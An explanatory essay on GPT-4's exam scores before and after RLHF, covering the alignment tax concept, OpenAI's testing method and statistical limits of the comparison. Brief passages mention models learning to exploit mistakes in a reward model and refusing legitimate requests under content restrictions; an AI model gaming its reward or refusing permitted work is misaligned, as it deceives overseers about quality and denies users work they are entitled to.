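# GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF, and what they show about the alignment tax

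## What is an alignment tax, and why compare a model with its own base model?

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that uses people's judgements of a model's responses to change how it responds. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people.

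OpenAI used these averages to test whether RLHF changes what the model is capable of. Developers use RLHF to make a model follow instructions, avoid falsehoods and decline harmful requests, but researchers had worried that such training would make the model lose some of its ability. They call this loss an alignment tax. OpenAI found no loss on average across the exams, and concluded that the later training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

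### From base model to RLHF model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of its training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is the base model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the post that announced the model, the text for GPT-4 included correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, weak and strong reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. A base model learns to continue all of it, and next-token prediction favours true or helpful continuations only as far as the text itself does.

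Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model responds. OpenAI did not publish the details of GPT-4's training, so the best guide to the RLHF part is InstructGPT, an earlier family of models OpenAI made from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three steps in training these models.

The work starts with demonstrations. Contractors wrote good responses to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

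The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model as a cheaper substitute for human judges. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Training fits these numbers to the contractors' choices, so that σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) estimates the probability that a contractor prefers response a to response b. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

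Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces a response y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from each score, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from the demonstration step, and β sets the penalty's strength. On average, the penalty grows as π moves away from π₀. Without it, the model tends to learn responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model.

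All this takes far less computation than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues reported 60 petaflop/s-days for reinforcement learning and 4.9 for the demonstration step, which together are less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

The effect on behaviour is still large. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt asks what a list called C is for in a short piece of code, then gives the code. GPT-3 continued with four lettered options, A to D, and no answer. InstructGPT explained that the list stores the values of the binomial coefficient as the function runs. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the difference, GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time, and InstructGPT's explanation is not quite right. But GPT-3's response is reasonable as next-token prediction, because many documents that contain such a question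 are quizzes.

A base model only continues documents, so giving it an exam paper won't reliably produce answers to mark. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's base model "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer the questions". The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the real question so that answering it is the obvious way to continue the pattern. One prompt that OpenAI used with GPT-4 starts as the answer key to an art history exam. It gives five questions, each with its options, a paragraph of explanation and the letter of the answer. It then gives the new question and stops where the explanation should start, so the model continues with an explanation and a letter.

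### Where the idea of a tax came from

In its general sense, an alignment tax is any extra cost of aligning an AI system rather than leaving it unaligned. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano had in mind a possible tension between making an AI competent and making it robustly try to do what its user wants.

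Christiano later posted the talk's slides as *AI alignment landscape*. In a summary beneath the post, a reader points out that in Christiano's scheme the tax applies to alignment, the effort to get a system to try to do the right thing, and not to competence, how well the system does what it tries to do. Developers can become more willing and able to accept the tax, or researchers can find methods that lower it. If the tax were zero, there would be no reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment removed all of a system's performance, the aligned system would be useless in practice.

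In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) examined the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. Their alignment method was only a prompt of 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They could therefore measure the tax by running the same model with and without the prompt. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models clearly worse and the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it made models of all sizes slightly worse.

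When Askell and colleagues changed the format of the Lambada questions, the score moved much more than it did when they added the alignment prompt, so formatting could distort any later measurement of the tax too. They also noted that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce performance, and RLHF is more intensive because it changes the model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3 the next year and used "alignment tax" for the resulting losses on several public tests, most of which they then reversed.

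Jan Leike, who co-led the alignment work on GPT-4, gives the definition that best fits the GPT-4 comparison. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he splits the alignment tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax.

A performance tax is a loss of performance against an unaligned baseline. Suppose the pretrained model scores Z on some capability X and the more aligned model scores Z′. The performance tax on X is positive if Z′ is lower than Z and negative if Z′ is higher. Leike also proposed converting this loss into money by estimating how much extra computation the aligned model needs, when it is used, to score Z again. If it can do so by always writing two responses and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

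The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, well above the share that computation alone would suggest. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Leike estimated this at about nine months for GPT-3, and about three months once OpenAI could reuse the data and code.

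Exam scores are evidence only about the performance tax. They don't reflect the six months OpenAI spent aligning GPT-4 before releasing it. Leike's definition also applies to each capability separately, so equal averages before and after RLHF don't rule out a tax on some of the exams.

### Why a small tax would matter

Alignment taxes matter because, as Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Leike described a market in which several companies have pretrained models of about equal ability. If one company aligns its model more thoroughly and the model gets worse at X, customers who care about X can move to a rival whose model is less aligned but better at X. Switching is easy for customers who use models through an API, so Leike thought that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive unless somebody enforced the same standards on everyone. He thought companies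 would have an incentive to avoid the tax even without competition, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of the harm that language models can do in programming tasks, uses the same three taxes and repeats the worry that they make alignment unappealing to competing developers.

Leike admitted that his evidence for the market argument was thin. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. But the products also differed in several other ways.

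A base model is also a poor baseline here because hardly any customer wants one. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. For most buyers, then, post-training as a whole carried a strongly negative tax. The competitor in the adoption argument is more plausibly another post-trained model that was trained to be helpful but skipped some of the training in caution. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike noted that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may impose their own tax when a model refuses legitimate requests. A comparison with the base model can show whether post-training damaged an ability, but it can't measure the tax from the cautious part of post-training, which a developer in a hurry would be tempted to drop.

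### What the comparison holds fixed

To tell whether post-training damaged GPT-4, though, the right comparison is with its own base model. The two models share an architecture, a size and a pretraining run, and the RLHF model started from the base model's weights, so a difference in their exam scores can only come from post-training, the way they were tested, or chance. A comparison with GPT-3.5 would not work because GPT-3.5 came from a different pretraining run.

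A before-and-after score measures the combined effect of everything in post-training. For GPT-4, that included a reward fitted to human preferences and, as OpenAI explained, an additional safety reward for refusing disallowed requests and not refusing acceptable ones. If practice in giving clear explanations raised exam scores by two points and another part of the training lowered them by two, the average would be the same as if neither had any effect.

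Default behaviour changes as well, and most of the confusion about such comparisons starts here. A model's capability is what it can do under the best available prompting, while its default behaviour is what it does with a plain request. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, by prompting or light training, and much of what a few-shot prompt does for a base model is elicitation. OpenAI's 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* used the word "coaxed" for how users got GPT-3 to perform tasks.

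In the InstructGPT work, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time when both models were given plain prompts. Two of the researchers then each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the better of the two texts placed before each of GPT-3's prompts, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%. GPT-3's weights were the same in both tests, so part of InstructGPT's lead came from a difference in default behaviour that a couple of hours' work on a prompt could remove. A more thorough search might have reduced the lead further.

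Leike's formula gives a different tax depending on which of the two goes into it. Given only the exam questions, the base GPT-4 would often have failed to answer, and RLHF would have looked like a very large improvement. OpenAI wanted to compare capability, so it gave both models few-shot prompts and compared them only on multiple-choice questions. It left out written answers because its way of collecting them probably favoured the model trained to follow instructions.

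## What did OpenAI test, and what did it report?

OpenAI put together a set of exams to compare GPT-4 with human candidates and with GPT-3.5, then also ran the multiple-choice parts on the base model. Its appendix on the base model has two short paragraphs and a table. Most of what we know about the procedure comes from a separate appendix on the exams in general, and it isn't always clear whether the base model went through the same steps.

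### The exams

The comparison has 28 rows. Fifteen are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit, in subjects from art history to statistics. The others are:

- the LSAT, for entry to law school
- the reading, writing and mathematics parts of the SAT, for entry to university
- the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, for graduate school
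- the local round of the US National Chemistry Olympiad
- AMC 10 and AMC 12, two school mathematics competitions
- MKSAP, a self-assessment test for doctors
- theory papers for three grades of sommelier

The comparison does not include the bar exam, GPT-4's best-known result, which OpenAI's partners at Casetext and Stanford CodeX ran. It also does not include the biology olympiad, which OpenAI had run on a much earlier version of GPT-4, from December 2022.

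OpenAI used the most recent publicly available official past exams, or bought practice exams from study books published in 2022 and 2023. For nearly every multiple-choice section, it obtained two exams, adjusted its prompts and settings on one, and ran the other once for the final score. This stops researchers from trying many prompts on the scored exam and keeping whichever happens to score best.

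OpenAI handled three exams differently. MKSAP had no matching practice exam, so OpenAI used the settings that had worked best on AP Biology. On the two AMC exams, OpenAI found a bug that cut off long responses, fixed it, and ran the exams again.

### One question from prompt to mark

OpenAI printed one complete multiple-choice prompt, the art history answer key with its five worked questions. The second asks which period of European art most influenced artists in New Spain, with the options Romanticism, Renaissance, Mannerism and Baroque. This could instead have been the new question for the model to answer.

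A program adds the question and its four options to the end of the answer key as Problem 6, followed by a heading for the explanation. The model continues the document from there. It might write that the Catholic Church shaped the art of New Spain, that Baroque art was closely tied to the Church, and that the other styles fit less well. The program stops the model when it reaches the phrase "The answer is therefore", which ends every worked example, or when it has written 512 tokens (a little under 400 words). The program then adds the phrase itself and an opening bracket, and the model fills in a letter. If the letter is D, the model gets the mark even if its reasoning is bad, because nobody marks the explanation.

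The explanation is partly random because OpenAI sampled it at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most likely next token. If the model gives a token probability p, sampling at temperature T replaces p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.3, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at about 79% and 21%. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token. At 0.3, the explanation can still differ from one run to the next, and a different explanation can lead to a different letter. OpenAI sampled only one explanation per question, so every score depends partly on chance.

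For most exams, OpenAI took the answer letter directly from GPT-4's explanation. For others, including the SAT, the GRE and AP Chemistry, it had GPT-4 read its own explanation and choose a letter at temperature 0. OpenAI found this mismatch in its code only after the evaluation, and believed it made little difference. It didn't say which method it used for the base model. If it used different methods for the base and RLHF models on the same exam, that could account for part of the change in score.

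The RLHF model was a snapshot, a saved copy of GPT-4's weights, from 1 March 2023, about two weeks before the release.

### The scores

The table below shows 14 of the 28 rows, including the five largest rises and the five largest falls. The percentages and question counts are OpenAI's, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Questions | Base model | RLHF model | Change in right answers |
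|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| Chemistry Olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AP Physics 2 | 45 | 62.2% | 71.1% | +4 |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +9 |
| MKSAP | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0% | 24.0% | −1 |
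| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5% | 66.2% | −5 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3% | 76.7% | −2 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% | −3 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| Average of all 28 rows | | 73.7% | 74.0% | |

The averages are nearly equal because the gains and losses on individual exams almost cancel out. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, and its score typically rose or fell by between five and six points.

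The average counts every row equally, however long the exam. Getting 34 fewer questions right than the base model on MKSAP lowered the RLHF model's average by about 0.1 points, while getting three more right on the AMC 12 raised it by about 0.4. The base model scored 5 out of 25 on the AMC 12, the expected score from guessing with five options per question.

The changes show no consistent pattern by subject. Chemistry and physics rose and both economics papers fell, but AMC 10 and AMC 12, which cover much of the same school mathematics, moved in opposite directions, and calculus fell while GRE Quantitative rose. The two methods of reading the answer letter don't explain the changes either. OpenAI used the separate step on three of the four exams that rose most, but also on SAT Writing, SAT Math and AP Environmental Science, which all fell by five to seven points. Many of the changes amount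 to three or four questions, so chance may account for much of the change.

### An exam without its pictures

OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the exams both with and without images, but did not say which version it compared with the base model. Judging from the scores, several of which match exactly, it was almost certainly the version without images.

On the AMC 10, the RLHF model scored 24%, or 6 right answers out of 25. According to AoPS Wiki, a reference site for competition mathematics, a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. Six right answers and no blanks make 36 points. In OpenAI's main results, GPT-4 scored 36 points without images and 30 with them.

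The other scores that can be checked also match GPT-4's results without images. On the AMC 12, 32% is 8 right answers, or 48 points, and GPT-4 scored 48 without images and 60 with them. On the Chemistry Olympiad, 63.3% is 38 out of 60, and GPT-4 scored 38 without images and 36 with them. OpenAI converted GRE results by multiplying the share of right answers by 40 and adding 130, so 67.5% on the quantitative part becomes 157. GPT-4 scored 157 without images and 163 with them.

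The same check isn't possible for the base model, because OpenAI reported no other exam scores for it. The base model presumably also received only text, since giving images to just one of the models would have made the comparison unfair.

Where an image was missing, OpenAI put a tag with the word "IMAGE" and a meaningless file name, so the model would receive a question about a supply and demand graph without the graph. Sometimes the wording and the options are enough to find the answer. Otherwise the model guesses or doesn't choose an answer. OpenAI noted that a common failed response on AP Statistics was that the answer couldn't be determined because there was no graph. It regarded scores without images as a lower limit on what a text-only model could do.

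Replying that a question lacks necessary information is sensible in conversation, but it earns no marks in an exam, while a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. RLHF may well make a model more likely to reply this way. The RLHF model could then score lower than a base model that guesses, even if it had lost no knowledge of statistics. OpenAI didn't report how often either model declined to choose an answer.

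The images matter most for AP Microeconomics, which had the largest fall in the comparison. When the RLHF model could see the images, it scored 90.0%, the same as the base model's score in the comparison. On AP Art History, it scored 81.3% with images, above the base model's 72.5%. The falls on these two exams are therefore not clear evidence that the model lost knowledge of economics or art history. RLHF may still have done some damage, because the base model might also have scored higher with images.

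Smaller gaps between the two versions may have nothing to do with images. The multiple-choice part of AP English Literature has no images, yet OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 69.1% in the version without images and 72.7% in the version with them. The difference is two questions out of 55 and probably comes from sampling the explanations twice.

The missing images probably did not produce the near-equal averages. OpenAI listed nine exams whose multiple-choice parts contain no images: SAT Reading, SAT Writing, MKSAP, the three sommelier papers, AP Psychology and the two AP English exams. On these, the base model averages 80.8% and the RLHF model 80.1%. The base model is now ahead instead of the RLHF model, but the averages are still within a point of each other.

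### Why the written answers are missing

Many of these exams also have a written part, and OpenAI ran GPT-4 on those parts for its main results. It gave the model each task as a plain request and sampled one response at a temperature of 0.6. For formal essays, it first showed the model one high-scoring GRE essay so that the response wouldn't be too terse, and it hired contractors experienced in grading such essays to mark the results. Human marking is slow, so OpenAI did not tune the prompt or temperature for these questions.

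OpenAI acknowledged that this procedure probably favoured the RLHF model. A base model might continue an essay task with another task or a page of advice for candidates, and a low mark would then be a poor measure of how well it can write.

Leaving out the written answers was therefore the right choice, but it narrows what the comparison covers. Choosing the best of four interpretations of a poem is a different task from writing an essay about it, and a multiple-choice calculus question doesn't test whether a model can write out a full solution. If RLHF had made GPT-4 worse at long written answers, these scores would not show it. OpenAI could have tested this more fairly by giving the base model several complete tasks with good answers before each new one, though it would have had to pay people to mark a second set of answers.

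### Three wordings of the conclusion

OpenAI stated its conclusion in three places, and the statements do not claim quite the same thing.

In the main text, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's capabilities on exams "appear to stem primarily from the pre-training process" and that RLHF does not significantly affect them. As evidence, it cited the multiple-choice questions, on which the base and RLHF models do "equally well on average across the exams we tested". Here OpenAI limited its claim to exams, but attributing the ability mainly to pre-training goes further than saying that RLHF left the scores about the same.

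OpenAI makes the broadest version of the claim in a note on model snapshots, without mentioning exams or averages: "RLHF does not significantly affect the base GPT-4 model's capability". It had just listed the three GPT-4 snapshots it used for different exams, and probably meant to reassure readers that mixing them did little harm. On its own, though, the sentence reads as a claim about capability in general, which fits awkwardly with the large gains after RLHF that OpenAI reported on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common falsehoods.

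The statement about base model capability that most readers will have seen appears next to the scores. In it, OpenAI wrote "post-training" where the other two statements have "RLHF". It treated the two terms as interchangeable here, although its account of the safety work also mentions supervised training on extra examples.

All three versions are hedged with "appear", "suggest" or "suggesting". Two include the word "significantly", which can only mean "much" here because OpenAI published no statistical test or margin of error for the comparison. The most careful summary, combining the narrowest parts of all three, is that the two models had nearly the same average score on multiple-choice questions from these exams.

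### What OpenAI did not publish or check

OpenAI published a percentage for each exam but not the models' answers to each question. On AP Chemistry, the base model got 35 questions right and the RLHF model got 43. Without the individual answers, readers can't tell whether the RLHF model got the same 35 right plus eight more, or got ten of those wrong and 18 others right. In the second case, post-training would have changed many more answers than the totals suggest.

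Outsiders can't easily replicate the results because the exam data sets are not available, as *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), which appeared in the same month as GPT-4, points out. The researchers gave the released GPT-4 their own exam and published the transcripts, but they had no access to the pre-RLHF model.

OpenAI also didn't say which model it used when it adjusted the prompts on the practice exams. A prompt that works well for one model can work less well for another. If OpenAI tuned the prompts on the RLHF model, this may have lowered the base model's scores and hidden a loss from RLHF. If it tuned them on the base model, the bias would favor the base model. Keeping the final exams separate doesn't remove this bias, because it only guards against prompts that suit particular questions.

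OpenAI checked whether exam questions appeared in the pretraining data, a problem called contamination. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, took three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training text. This method misses a question that appears in slightly different words. It can also flag a question wrongly, partly because it ignores the answers.

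The share of questions that matched GPT-4's training data varied widely by exam. OpenAI found no matches for SAT Writing and one for AP Biology, but matches for 45 of the 55 questions in AP English Literature. Literature exams quote published works, so some of those matches may be to the quoted passages rather than the questions. The version of GPT-4 with images scored 75.6% on the matched literature questions and 60.0% on the other ten. On the LSAT it did better on the unmatched questions, scoring 83.6% on those and 64.1% on the matched ones. OpenAI found differences in each direction about equally often and concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

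For its main results, OpenAI ran each exam with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower score. The comparison with the base model includes those questions. For example, the AMC 10 score of 36 points is for the full exam, and the score without the contaminated questions is 38.

Both models were trained on any exam questions in the pretraining text, and remembering those questions would tend to raise both scores. Contamination therefore matters less for comparing GPT-4 before and after RLHF than for ranking it against people. However, the score changes on some exams may partly reflect whether RLHF disturbed the model's memory, not only its reasoning.

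Exam questions in the RLHF data would be a more serious problem, because they could raise only the RLHF model's score and hide a loss. OpenAI did not check for them, but thought any particular question was unlikely to be there because the RLHF data set is vastly smaller than the pretraining set.

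## How large a loss could the test have missed?

OpenAI published no margin of error for its comparison, so the calculations below estimate one using only its scores and question counts. They make an average loss of much more than two points unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. It could have missed a much larger loss on any single exam or subject.

### The margin of error on the average

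Subtracting the base model's score from the RLHF model's on each exam gives 28 differences. They average +0.3 points but vary a lot from exam to exam, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Dividing 6.8 by the square root of 28 gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the average. The 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus about two standard errors, or −2.3 to +2.9 points. A true average change anywhere in that range would be reasonably compatible with the scores.

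The interval is calculated as if the 28 exams were a sample of all the exams OpenAI might have used. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, similarly treats test questions as draws from a larger unseen population, which makes a score an estimate of an underlying skill. OpenAI didn't choose its exams at random, and more than half of them are AP exams, so the interval is only a rough guide to how RLHF affects exam scores in general.

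A test's minimum detectable effect, as Miller calls it, is usually defined as the smallest true difference that would give a statistically significant result 80% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.6 points here. If the true average loss from RLHF were two points, a test with this much noise would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference.

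A loss of two percentage points would not be trivial. The base model got 26.3% of the answers wrong on average, so a loss that size would mean about 8% more wrong answers.

The exams contain 3,338 questions in total. Even on a test of a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models.

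### Medicine and wine

OpenAI's average weights every exam equally. Weighting every question equally instead reverses the result, because the base model got 2,604 questions right and the RLHF model got 2,597.

| What counts equally | Base model | RLHF model | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.3 | −2.3 to +2.9 |
| Exams, without MKSAP | 73.5% | 74.0% | +0.5 | −2.3 to +3.2 |
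| Questions | 78.0% | 77.8% | −0.2 | −2.1 to +1.7 |
| Questions, without MKSAP | 78.1% | 79.3% | +1.2 | −1.1 to +3.4 |

The intervals for questions assume that, within each exam, whether one model gets a question right is independent of whether the other does. That is almost certainly wrong for two versions of the same model, so these intervals are probably too wide.

The reversal comes from the medical test, MKSAP. The base model got 34 more questions right on it, while the RLHF model led by 27 questions across all the other exams. The three sommelier exams account for 23 of those 27. Medicine and wine together supply 62% of all the questions, so the question-weighted average mostly measures performance in those two subjects. On the other 24 exams, the RLHF model was ahead by four questions out of 1,279.

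I don't read much into the change of sign, because all four intervals include zero. But it does mean OpenAI's small positive difference is no evidence that RLHF helped.

The fall on MKSAP, from 77.9% to 74.7%, deserves more attention than the larger falls on short exams. MKSAP has no images, so missing images can't explain the fall, and it has enough questions to give a fairly precise score. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from −6.7 to +0.4 points, which only just includes zero.

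But both models answered the same questions, and a paired test uses this by counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If RLHF made no difference, these should split about evenly between the two models.

Suppose the RLHF model lost 115 of the base model's right answers on MKSAP and gained 81 new ones. The net loss is 34, as OpenAI reported, and there are 196 questions that only one model got right. If each model were equally likely to be the one that got each of those questions right, the standard deviation of the difference would be √196, or 14, so 34 is about 2.4 standard deviations from zero. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

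In a paired test, the same 34-question gap would be significant if the models disagreed on no more than about 300 of the 1,080 questions. They would disagree on about 390 if their results were independent, and two versions of one model should disagree on considerably fewer. So a paired test on this exam alone could well have found a significant loss.

MKSAP is one of 28 exams, and we singled it out only after looking at all of them. For its loss to be statistically significant after correcting for 28 comparisons, the models would have to disagree on fewer than about 120 questions. The prompt settings borrowed from AP Biology may also have suited one model better than the other. MKSAP is the best candidate for a real loss in the comparison, but the published scores don't establish that the loss is real.

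### Four calculus questions

Readers have also picked out AP Calculus BC, with much less reason. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, one reader suggested that RLHF might have harmed GPT-4's performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another pointed to the nine-point fall on AP Calculus BC, which the first reader thought made the idea more plausible.

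The base model got 30 out of 45 questions right on this exam and the RLHF model got 26, so the nine-point drop is a difference of four questions. If the results were independent, the usual formula would give an interval for the change from about −29 to +11 points. This interval is approximate because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, which requires a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and 24 of OpenAI's 28 exams have 100 or fewer.

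Comparing the two models' answers question by question wouldn't make this result statistically significant either. The evidence of a loss would be strongest if the RLHF model missed four questions that the base model got right and gained none. If RLHF had no effect, each of those four questions would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way one time in eight. That is 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold. Any other pattern with the same totals would be weaker evidence, because it would include gains as well as losses.

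When OpenAI ran the RLHF model on this exam with images, it got 25 questions right, so its score of 26 was probably not just bad luck. This is slight evidence that the fall was real, but we have no second run of the base model to compare.

The original suggestion was about mathematics, and AP Calculus BC is only one of six mathematics exams in the comparison. The others are SAT Math, GRE Quantitative, AP Statistics, AMC 10 and AMC 12. Across all six, the base model and the RLHF model each got 142 of 233 questions right.

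The six math exams together have a margin of error of about eight points in either direction, so they don't prove that mathematical ability was unchanged. But anyone who cites the calculus result as evidence of harm would also need to explain why GRE Quantitative rose by ten points. The evidence for a gain in chemistry is stronger than the evidence for a loss in calculus. The RLHF model got 15 more of the 120 questions on the two chemistry exams right. If the results were independent, chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in 20, which is not surprising with this many subjects.

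### Gains and losses that cancel out

RLHF may have raised scores in some subjects and lowered them in others, which the average would not show. If so, the changes should vary more from exam to exam than chance alone would produce.

For an exam with n questions, let d be the change in score and p the average of the two models' scores, both as fractions. If RLHF had no effect and the results were independent, the variance of d would be about 2p(1 − p)/n. Dividing d² by this variance gives a ratio that would average 1 by chance, and a higher ratio means a more surprising change. The ratio is 0.8 for AP Calculus BC, 2.3 for AP Chemistry and 3.0 for MKSAP, the highest of any exam.

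The total for the 28 exams is 21.5. Chance alone would give a total of about 28 on average, and one above 21.5 about four times in five. It would also give the changes a standard deviation of about 7.9 points, and the actual figure is 6.8. This calculation shows no sign of hidden gains and losses. Even the 13-point changes on AP Chemistry and AP Microeconomics could arise by chance on short exams.

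However, this result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Two versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy. If their results have a correlation of r within each exam, the variance from chance is multiplied by 1 − r, and the total of 21.5 becomes 21.5/(1 − r).

With a correlation of 0.5, the total would be 43. Chance alone would produce a larger total only about three or four times in 100, so the variation between exams would now look real. Chance would account for a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, and the rest would reflect true changes, up or down, of nearly four points on a typical exam. At correlations below about 0.48, the total would not be significant at the 5% level.

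A correlation of 0.5 would mean that the two models disagreed about the right answer to roughly 16% of the questions. We don't know the actual figure, but 16% is plausible. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared language models with versions compressed to use less memory and found a median disagreement of 12% across 1,707 comparisons. RLHF presumably changes a model's answers more than compression does, so the figure for GPT-4 could be higher than 12%.

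OpenAI ran the RLHF model twice on three exams that have no images (AP Psychology, AP English Language and AP English Literature), which gives a small hint about how repeatable the answers are. The totals changed by one, one and two questions, whereas independent runs would typically have differed by two to five. Two runs of one model should agree more than a base model and an RLHF model do, so we can conclude only that the independence assumption can be badly wrong.

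The published scores therefore can't tell us whether RLHF left each subject alone or made modest changes that cancelled out.

### What the individual answers would add

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that an average is the wrong measure of what a model has forgotten, because remembering one fact doesn't make up for losing another. They count the questions a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, and separately count those that went from wrong to right.

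For GPT-4, we can only put limits on these counts. The RLHF model lost at least 68 right answers, because its scores fell by a total of 68 questions on 15 exams. By the same reasoning, it gained at least 61. So at least 129 questions changed between right and wrong, though the two models' totals differ by only seven. If the two models' results were independent within each exam, about 1,060 questions would have changed.

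A model can lose a correct answer without losing knowledge. If it guesses correctly before RLHF and incorrectly afterwards, it hasn't forgotten anything, and Harmon and colleagues correct for this. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among k options. If the scores before and after RLHF are a and b, guessing turns a share (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1) of the answers from right to wrong, and the same share from wrong to right. On AP Calculus BC, assuming four options per question, that is about two questions in each direction. Even an answer lost for some other reason may still be in the model but harder to elicit.

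Similar total scores are weak evidence that two models get the same questions right. In Singh's data, both models had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In another case, two compressed versions of the same model were 0.6 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. One version alone solved about 9% of the 1,000 problems, and the other alone solved nearly as many.

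GPT-4's individual answers would also allow a paired test on all the questions, with a smaller margin of error. If one model was right and the other wrong on 16% of the questions, the 95% margin on the question-weighted change would be about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 if the models' results were independent. OpenAI could have published a table with four counts for each exam (both right, both wrong, only the base model right, only the RLHF model right) without releasing any copyrighted questions.

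Sampling several explanations per question and averaging their marks would also have helped, because it reduces the noise from sampling answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

In Miller's worked example, which uses 198 questions and invented but reasonable noise levels, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Sampling more answers would have helped most on GPT-4's short exams, where there were no more questions to add.

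### Finding no loss and showing there was none

OpenAI's comparison did not find a loss, but that does not show there was none. A three-question exam would probably not find a loss either. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, writes that researchers often mistake a non-significant result for proof that an effect is absent.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, then usually runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than it. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the two models count as equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

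A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within an equivalence test's margin. *NOLLI* (2026) introduces a set of puzzles in English and Korean, and its equivalence test allows a ten-point margin between the languages. All 12 models were equivalent within that margin, though a paired test found significant differences for four of them, the largest being 4.8 points. A developer who cared about a three-point difference would have needed a smaller margin and might have reached another conclusion.

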